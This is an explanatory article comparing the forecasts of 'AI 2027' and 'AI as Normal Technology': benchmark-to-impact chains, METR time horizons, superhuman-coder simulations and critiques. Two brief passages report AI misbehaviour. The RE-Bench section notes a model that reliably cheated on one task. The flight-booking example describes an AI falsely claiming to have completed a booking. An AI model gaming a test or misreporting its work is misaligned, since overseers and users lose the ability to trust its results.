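# From benchmark scores to real-world effect in AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

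## What do the two accounts predict, and where do they part?

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", both published in April 2025, are accounts of how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. They agree about much of what AI systems can do today and, to a surprising degree, about how the systems will score on tests over the next few years. They disagree about what those scores will lead to, and their timelines differ by decades.

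*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, written as a story, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds an AI system in March 2027 that programs better than any human engineer. The system speeds up OpenBrain's own research, and during that year the company's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it with them, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

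In *AI as Normal Technology*, published on 15 April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University put forward a very different view. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still bring enormous change. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

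### From a test score to an effect on the world

Arguments about the pace of AI usually start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score near the top, because the scores no longer distinguish them.

A raw score is hard to interpret, which is one reason the *AI 2027* team relies on a different measure, the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, devised it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, at which an AI system should succeed at a stated rate. The AI usually finishes sooner than the expert. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario,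 start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025. Its horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, meaning it should succeed about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The horizon is longer at a 50% success rate. METR (2026) put it at 60 minutes for the same model after re-estimating its horizons on a new set of tasks.

A benchmark score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic use five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 on them, close to the median human's 0.66 after eight hours. But testers got the model's score by running several attempts and keeping the best one, and a single attempt scores lower.

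Even if a benchmark score is sound, several things have to happen before it matters to anyone outside the test. "AI as Normal Technology" uses law as an example. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people who take the bar exam. The model must also be able to do real legal work, such as drafting an argument for a client from a messy file without inventing cases. If it can, someone has to put it to use, either in a product for lawyers or inside the company that built it. Law firms in general then have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. The price of legal services and the number of lawyers who find jobs would probably not change until then.

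The chain from benchmark scores to real-world effect can break at any step. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in law it breaks early, because the bar exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on skills that are hard to examine. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. He also pairs each stage of the chain with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so even a very good result is evidence only about the first stage. Uplift studies test whether a product helps by comparing how fast or how well people work with and without AI. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the deeper reorganisation that comes later.

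Two terms for the later steps, deployment and diffusion, are often confused. Deployment means making a capability available to users, which a company with a popular chatbot can do overnight for hundreds of millions of people. Diffusion is the slow social process by which people come to use a technology and rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference in a guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, which is now also named AI as Normal Technology. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, though adoption would have seemed instantaneous to anyone who looked only at deployment.

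### A date for a lab and a date for the world

With the chain in view, it becomes clear that the two sides are dating different events.

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company will *internally* develop what they call a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require a product, a customer or a change in any other industry. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder and plans to keep the system in-house for the foreseeable future. Outside the company, change happens at an ordinary pace. In late 2026, for example, bureaucracy and procurement rules are still slowing the US Department of Defense's integration of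 OpenBrain's products.

AI 2027 shortens the path from benchmark scores to real-world effect by making the company that builds the AI, OpenBrain, its most important user. OpenBrain uses its AI to build better AI, and slow adoption by law firms and hospitals does not delay this loop. Superhuman coding labour makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because other parts of research become the bottleneck. In the scenario, that is still enough to reach systems that overturn everything else soon afterwards.

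Narayanan and Kapoor date AI's transformative effects only loosely, and Narayanan says they will unfold "over decades". The *AI 2027* team has often asked the pair what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045. In their newsletter, they argue that writing scenarios by year makes sense only for someone who thinks the technology's own logic fixes the outcome, whereas they think people and institutions will decide much of it. They also doubt that anyone can see that far ahead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, it was worth preparing for an industrial world, but nobody could usefully have predicted electricity or computers.

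The *AI 2027* team regards this refusal as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their position is consistent, but its drawback is that very little news about AI models can count against it. They do name one exception, conceding that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself through its own research.

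Taken literally, the two forecasts could both come true. A company might have a superhuman coder in 2027, and the economy might still take decades to absorb AI. The two accounts conflict over what happens in between. Kokotajlo and colleagues think automated research leads quickly to AI so capable that the usual obstacles to diffusion stop mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of those obstacles lie outside the AI system, in the need for real-world experience and in other people's habits and rules, so a better technical design cannot remove them. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison of the two accounts by Second Thoughts, sums up the normal-technology view in a question: "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of things people can do.

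The title *AI 2027* has caused a misunderstanding about the team's forecasts. In a November 2025 note, the team explained that 2027 had been its modal, or single most likely, year for AGI at publication, and that its medians, the years by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ widely when a forecast has a long tail. Lifland's 80% range for the superhuman coder, for example, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, with a median of 2030. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had already moved later by the time they published.

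### What the two sides agreed on in November 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The participants looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

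A central concept in the essay is "strong AGI", which the six writers define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until then. When it automates one part of a job or research process, something else becomes the bottleneck and people move to that. They agree just as firmly that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider their framework to have failed if that happened.

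The writers on both sides expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, even the two who are known for distrusting benchmarks. They think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of 2025. These include question-and-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, and tests where the AI has to carry out work, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench, which consists of real software problems. A single system might do all this without special tuning for each test.

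Neither the *AI 2027* team nor Narayanan and Kapoor would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London by accident, whereas an AI system might get lost in the page for no obvious reason, fail to make the booking and then claim to have made it. Both sides accept that a system can do well on average and still fail, in its worst cases, more badly than any person would. They disagree about how long such flaws will last. The *AI 2027* team thinks they will plausibly be gone within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to persist for much longer.

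Neither side expects strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely". Its members had moved their median forecasts later since April, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their model.

| Forecaster | Median for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median for strong AGI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
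| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a median date. The closest they come is saying that they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Even Lifland's median of 2035 falls about four decades before the end of that period.

The two sides expect nearly the same benchmark results but differ widely on AI's real-world effect. Both accept that an AI's score exceeds its usefulness, and Asterisk locates their disagreement in the size of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a system could resolve SWE-Bench problems better than any person and still not be ready to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team thinks that some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

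Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast allowed from the start for a gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance. They guessed that the first AI agents to saturate RE-Bench would still need substantial supervision on real tasks that take a person eight hours. They estimate this gap in months of AI progress and expect further research to close it. On the normal-technology view, such research can't close a good part of the gap, because that part consists of work that has to happen outside the lab.

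By late 2026, AI systems were much closer to saturating benchmarks. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it put the best AI score below 1%. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. METR cautioned in May 2026 that its task suite could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached.

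Both sides had forecast scores like these, so the scores do little to decide between them. Better evidence would have to come from real work, and benchmarks can't practically test all of it. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan joined three colleagues in examining Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They faulted Google for withholding the code and the logs, and for calling an instruction of many thousands of lines a single prompt. But they counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck. They argued that benchmark testing is effectively impossible for tasks of that length, partly because of the cost, and that independent evaluators will have to study single long projects closely instead.

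## How does AI 2027 turn a benchmark score into a date?

*AI 2027* depends above all on when the superhuman coder arrives. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic (then a part-time intern at METR) and professional forecasters from FutureSearch used two methods to forecast that date. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can handle coding projects as long as a lab's hardest ones. The other starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench and adds time for the difficulties of real work that RE-Bench leaves out. The trends are based on measurements, but the forecasters relied mostly on judgement to estimate how much time to add for the gap between benchmarks and real work, and their estimates differ by years.

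### What counts as a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's definition requires that 5% of a lab's computing budget be enough to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each completing tasks on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, not by how fast the AI writes or "thinks". On paper, a lab with 200 research engineers would gain the coding labour of 180,000 copies of its best one.

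The coding has to cover every human researcher's area of expertise. It includes implementing experiments, but not coming up with them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic don't require research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, but they expect the first superhuman coder to have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a leading lab. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power they expect a lab to spend on automated research by then.

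To reach its dates, AI 2027 also assumes that no pandemic, nuclear war or serious break in the supply chain interrupts AI development, and that neither governments nor the labs themselves slow it down.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The trend comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from steps that take a programmer one second to projects that take 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Then they ran AI models on each task about eight times and fitted a curve for each model:

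p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. They also found that the 50% horizon of leading models released from 2019 to 2025 doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

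To get a date from this trend, Lifland and Jurkovic need a starting horizon, a required horizon, a doubling time and a view on whether the doubling time will change. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, a compromise between the success rates that different kinds of AI might need. An AI with skills as even as a person's could do the job with a success rate somewhat below 50%, because the human times come only from successful attempts. The AI systems of 2025 had much more uneven skills and might have needed over 90%. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to fall in between, and METR already reported horizons at 80%.

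The required horizon is where Lifland allows for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. He thinks an AI that can fairly consistently do real tasks that take the best people six months should be able to automate large coding projects. On METR's tasks, he raises the requirement to ten years. (Lifland and Jurkovic call the whole set of tasks HCAST, after its largest part.) He has several reasons for thinking that a given horizon on these tasks is worth less than the same horizon at work:

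- The tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, and he guesses that poor feedback is the most important of them.
- The people METR timed were competent but not the best in the world, and some were not experts in the task at hand.
- They came to each task cold, like new hires. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

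A slow human baseline makes a task look long, which overstates the ability of any AI that completes it. Lifland also sees one reason to lower the requirement, because METR scores some work more strictly than a real employer would. He gives no formula for weighing these points. Ten years is the middle of his 80% interval, which runs from one month to 1,200 years. He defends the upper end by saying that the gaps could be very big.

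Jurkovic estimates that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years. He points out that METR's human testers had a time horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before it can do month-long ones. His estimate and his co-author's differ by a factor of 80.

For the doubling time, AI 2027 weighs the long-run figure of seven months against two faster ones: 3.5 months for METR's tasks since 2024 and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-Bench. It settles on 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9. That estimate looks reasonable beside the 143 days (4.7 months) that Kwa and colleagues give for a fit to 2024 models, but it extends the recent pace for years on the basis of few models.

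### How much the allowance costs

A simplified calculation with Lifland's central values shows how his allowance affects the date. Unlike the full model, it leaves out AI's help with AI research along the way.

All the durations are working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so six months is 1,000 hours and ten years is 20,000. Going from 15 minutes to 1,000 hours takes about 12 doublings, and going to 20,000 hours takes about 16.3. The twentyfold allowance for the gap between benchmarks and reality therefore adds 4.3 doublings.

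If every doubling takes 4.5 months, those 4.3 doublings add about 19 months. Lifland and Jurkovic also consider a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but the thirteenth takes only 1.3, and the first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. The 4.3 doublings come late on this curve, so they add less than five months. On a third curve, which they think less likely, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

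| Assumed curve | Months to 1,000 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Cost of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 32 | 37 | under 5 months |
| Constant doubling time | 54 | 73 | 19 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 96 | 168 | 72 months |

If we count from March 2025, the 20,000-hour requirement is met in spring 2028 in the top row, spring 2031 in the middle row and 2039 in the bottom row. So the same belief about the gap between tests and real work can delay the date by a few months or by six years, depending on the assumed curve.

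The effect is even clearer over Lifland's whole interval for the required time horizon, which runs from one month to 1,200 years. Going from the bottom of that interval to the top takes more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but only 13 months if each doubling is shorter than the last. In the second case, even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total. Someone who accepts the superexponential curve can concede an enormous gap between benchmarks and reality and hardly change the date. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree eightyfold about the required horizon and still both get a median of 2027 from this method.

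The date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and in April 2025 the evidence for this was thin. The horizon had been growing faster since 2024, but this could also have been a one-time change to a faster, steady pace. The other argument was conceptual and started from people, for whom the step from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than the step from one day to two days. Lifland later told AXRP that an AI that can do a 100-year task already has nearly all the planning and error-correcting skills it needs for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate skills. Lifland and Jurkovic admitted that the pattern in people might not carry over to AI systems, which had so far succeeded more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

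AI 2027 also considered the argument that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, but treated it as uncertain in 2025. An infinite horizon would require the curve to bend upwards eventually. METR grades whether a model completes a task, not whether it does better than a person would, so the horizon stays finite as long as the success rate keeps falling with task length. Even if the curve must bend, it might not do so in the range that matters for the forecast.

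Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a lengthening one. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland told AXRP that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave the first two curves similar weight because he didn't know of much empirical support for that view and other people seemed to disagree. He said in the same interview that the method's two biggest limitations are that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

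### From the required horizon to a date

To count as a superhuman coder, an AI must have a long horizon, work quickly and run in many copies. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore add a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. They then subtract 1.2 months because labs have better models internally than the ones METR can test. Finally, they shorten the whole path because they assume that increasingly capable AI speeds up the research.

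AI 2027 uses a simulation rather than combining the central values as the calculation above does. For most quantities, the forecaster gives an 80% interval, and the computer fits a lognormal distribution to it, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends, so an interval from one month to 1,200 years has a median of ten years. The simulation draws a value for every quantity, calculates when the superhuman coder arrives, and repeats this many times. Lifland's median arrival date was August 2027.

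In METR's own extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, at 50% success between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Lifland's median is earlier, although his central requirement is 120 times as long and at a stricter success rate. The earlier date comes from his faster doubling time, the weight he gives to shrinking doubling times and the expected help of AI in AI research, rather than from anything about METR's tasks.

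### Starting from RE-Bench and adding the gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the other method, which he and Jurkovic call benchmarks and gaps. It lists the difficulties that the tests miss and estimates how long each will take to overcome, instead of raising one requirement to cover them all.

AI 2027 begins with the saturation of RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of the seven tasks. They drop one because a model can too easily succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found a way to prevent the cheating. They define saturation as an average score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. They think the best person could average roughly that score with eight hours for each task.

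AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores on RE-Bench, because benchmark scores often follow that shape. The data could not show where the curve would level off, so AI 2027 assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. The fit put saturation in 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges, partly because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch allowed for saturation as late as January 2031.

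AI 2027 places seven gaps after saturation. Each has a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so an AI crosses the gaps in order and their durations can be added. At the first milestone, the AI does month-long software projects with clear instructions and automatic tests, in up to 20,000 lines of code. The codebase then grows to more than 500,000 lines, the tests and clear instructions are removed, and so on until the AI works on a lab's actual projects, fast and cheaply enough to meet the definition. A forecaster's estimate for a gap covers only what the AI still has to learn after the earlier milestones. Lifland, for instance, shortens the feedback gap because he thinks an AI that can manage huge coding projects must already have learned to cope with some poor feedback.

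The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with the 80% interval in brackets. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two of its forecasters.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work in very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
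| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects of a leading lab | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
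| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Sum of medians** | | **about 43** | **about 33** | **about 75** |
| **Sum without time horizon and cost and speed** | | **about 18** | **about 11** | **about 48** |

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and 31 of those months come from the five gaps that concern how far real work differs from a tidy test. The other two gaps, time horizon and cost-and-speed, add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 22 for Jurkovic and 26 for FutureSearch, so the forecasters nearly agree about the trends.

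These sums only approximate each forecaster's median total, because medians don't generally add up. Each gap has a long tail of possible delays (Lifland gives the feedback gap a 10% chance of taking more than 45 months), and a typical run of the simulation may include at least one long gap. The medians would add up exactly only if all the gaps were long or short together. The simulation links them with a correlation of 0.7, so the true median of the total should be somewhat higher than the sum in the table.

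The totals also differ from calendar time, because the simulation gets through the months faster as AI begins to help with research, and more slowly from about 2028 if investment and the supply of researchers can't keep growing as they have. Lifland and Jurkovic list adoption lag as another possible slowdown but give no figure for it. This omission is small for a forecast about a lab that uses its own AI, provided that the lab can reorganise its work without much delay.

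### Which gaps rest on data

Lifland and Jurkovic say that they have better data for the time horizon and for cost and speed, and that they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

Even the estimate for the time-horizon gap mixes measurement with guesswork. Lifland guesses that an AI which saturates RE-Bench would succeed about 60% of the time on eight-hour tasks. Given METR's figures on how horizons shrink at higher success rates, its 80% horizon would be about 2.5 hours. The midpoint of Lifland's range for the horizon required at the first milestone is about 90 hours, roughly five doublings away, and the midpoint of his range for the doubling time at that stage is three months. Five doublings would therefore take 15 months, close to the 18 in the table. METR's data support the general pace, but nobody can yet measure the doubling time that will hold after RE-Bench saturates. Lifland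 and Jurkovic guess that crossing the later gaps will raise the horizon to about six months, which is also the horizon Lifland requires for real work in the trend method.

For cost and speed, the forecasters could use price records. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. On RE-Bench, the cost seemed to fall tenfold in four months. From these figures, Lifland estimated that a thirtyfold fall would take about 4 to 18 months, and then widened the range. FutureSearch gave more weight to a slower rate of tenfold a year. In December 2025, Lifland found a mistake in how he had combined cost with speed. His corrected reasoning would have given about 8 months using the RE-Bench data and about 23 months using Epoch AI's, compared with 6.9 months in the forecast.

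The estimate for the engineering gap has less evidence behind it. In METR's tasks, the amount of code grows roughly in proportion to task length. Lifland treated the jump to very large codebases as two more doublings at three months each. He then halved the total from six months to three, because nothing else about the tasks gets harder at this step, and allowed for uncertainty of a factor of six in either direction. FutureSearch thought a real system might have to understand a million lines of code, and that producing training data that complex could be a huge challenge.

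On feedback loops, Jurkovic used METR's results on tidier and messier tasks as a rough check, but he called his number mostly an intuitive guess. Lifland multiplied three guesses: how many months of progress an AI would lose without intermediate feedback, how much further it is from there to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and how much of the distance the earlier milestones would already have covered. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges into an interval of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. He also wrote that AI's progress on easily checked tasks had consistently surprised him, but its effect on real work, though visible, had been smaller than he would have expected.

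FutureSearch's figure is much larger, for reasons that have less to do with code. Its forecasters think the AI will need to remember and balance the wishes of dozens of people in an organisation, and that those wishes are hard to work out and keep changing. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise this problem, since part of it lies in the organisation.

The forecasters estimate the three remaining gaps by judgement alone. They all think an AI that has got this far will easily handle parallel projects and a lab's special skills. Lifland explains his specialization figure only by saying that it feels a little harder than parallel projects. For the "other" gap, he and Jurkovic give numbers without reasons. FutureSearch gives the same reasons, word for word, for that gap as for the feedback gap, so its total may count one difficulty twice. If it does, correcting this would remove part of the difference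 between its total and Lifland's, but most of the difference would remain.

The forecasters defined milestones that could in principle be tested, but the benchmarks needed to test them didn't exist in April 2025, so it would be unfair to blame the forecasters for the lack of data. Still, a reader who sees a simulation with probability curves could easily mistake the result for a measurement. In December 2025, the team added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain.

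### The dates of April 2025

Each entry below gives the median year for the superhuman coder and the 80% interval, as Lifland and Jurkovic published them in April 2025.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
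| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The bottom row shows each forecaster's actual opinion. The forecasters considered the two methods along with influences the methods leave out, such as geopolitics and the economy. They reached their opinions by judgement and published no calculation. Lifland's median was December 2028 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method and 2030 overall, so this last step added about as much time as any single item in his list of gaps.

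Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of the superhuman coder under benchmarks and gaps runs from 2025, the year he published it, to after 2050. This forecast supports the claim that 2027 is a serious possibility, but it is too wide to show that the superhuman coder will arrive that year. All the April simulations did have 2027 among the most likely years. The team has since revised the dates more than once, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did.

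The scenario's date did not come from these simulations. Lifland told AXRP that the team produced the timelines forecast late in the project, when moving the superhuman coder to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. The forecast mainly served to explain their reasoning. The original date came more from a view Kokotajlo held in 2024, before METR had published its time horizons. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, and that labs had not yet scaled up training on such tasks very much. He also thought almost every benchmark would be saturated by 2026 or 2027 if trends continued.

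The modelling changed Lifland's own estimate before publication. A year earlier, his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s. He moved it to about 2031 after METR published its trend and he had worked through the forecast.

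## Which criticisms moved AI 2027's dates?

In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters pushed their dates back by years, but by August 2026 they had reversed most of that change. Critics caused some of these revisions, mostly by finding errors in the calculations rather than by disputing the underlying assumptions. Lifland now disagrees with his main critic more than he did at the start about the shape of the time-horizon curve, which is the assumption that matters most.

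### The shape of the curve

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique in June 2025. The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a long reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings take at most 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Titotal pointed out that this date stays the same even if the starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter, at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The same change delays the superhuman coder by only about eight months, assuming Lifland's central requirement of ten years of work and leaving aside AI's help with research. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than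 13 years.

Titotal also argued that the past data could not single out this curve. METR had published only 11 measurements. Titotal fitted two upward-bending curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. Titotal then drew six possible trajectories, each defensible by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

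The team agreed that many curves fit. Lifland replied to the nanosecond thought experiment that it makes no sense to change only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also have a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This is a good answer, but it gives no reason to believe in the 10%. At 8%, which is Lifland's central estimate for the later model, the doublings would take 56 months in total instead of 45, and the AI would meet the ten-year requirement about five months later. In April 2025, the forecasters had not treated the 10% as uncertain.

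He did drop one of the April arguments for the curve. Labs seemed to be releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and the forecasters had counted this as further evidence of acceleration. Titotal showed that it is evidence against acceleration, because shrinking delays make progress look faster from outside than it is.

Lifland concluded, however, that he should have given the curve itself more than a 45% chance. He now found the argument from infinite horizons convincing, though the forecasters had treated it as uncertain in April. The argument depends on measuring a task by how long it takes people, not by how hard it is. By that measure, an AI that beats people at every coding task, however long, has an infinite horizon, even if there are still problems it can't solve.

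Lifland illustrates this with human programmers sped up a hundredfold. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If the attempts were independent and the programmers could tell when they had succeeded, they would reach an 80% success rate even with only a 2% chance of success on each attempt.

He also still argues that long projects draw on the same planning and error-correcting skills. Titotal thought long tasks might well be harder for language models, because the models learn from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

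Even if the curve must bend upwards somewhere, the forecast depends on where. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial for tasks that take people weeks to months. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, and they implied that his curve speeds up too early. METR's tasks cannot yet show where the curve bends, because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

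### The error that moved the date

Titotal had more success with the simpler test of running the model backwards and comparing the result with the past. The model's AI R&D progress multiplier measures how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it. In the backward run, the multiplier was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

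The cause turned out to be a coding error. Lifland's multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, and the program has to fill in the values between. It took the geometric mean of the two ends as the value at the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the speed-up that AI adds:

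1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The program therefore used a much larger AI research speedup than he intended, years before AI could automate coding. According to the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, correcting this error alone moves the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later.

With the error fixed, the superexponential curve matches METR's past measurements much better than before, while the constant-doubling curve matches the earliest ones worse. This supports the superexponential curve less than it seems to. The team had not checked the model against past measurements before publishing, so it calls the good match largely luck. It also gives little weight to the earliest measurements, which METR made with a different kind of task.

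Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. After the team addressed everything the two critics had raised and made a few small fixes of its own, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

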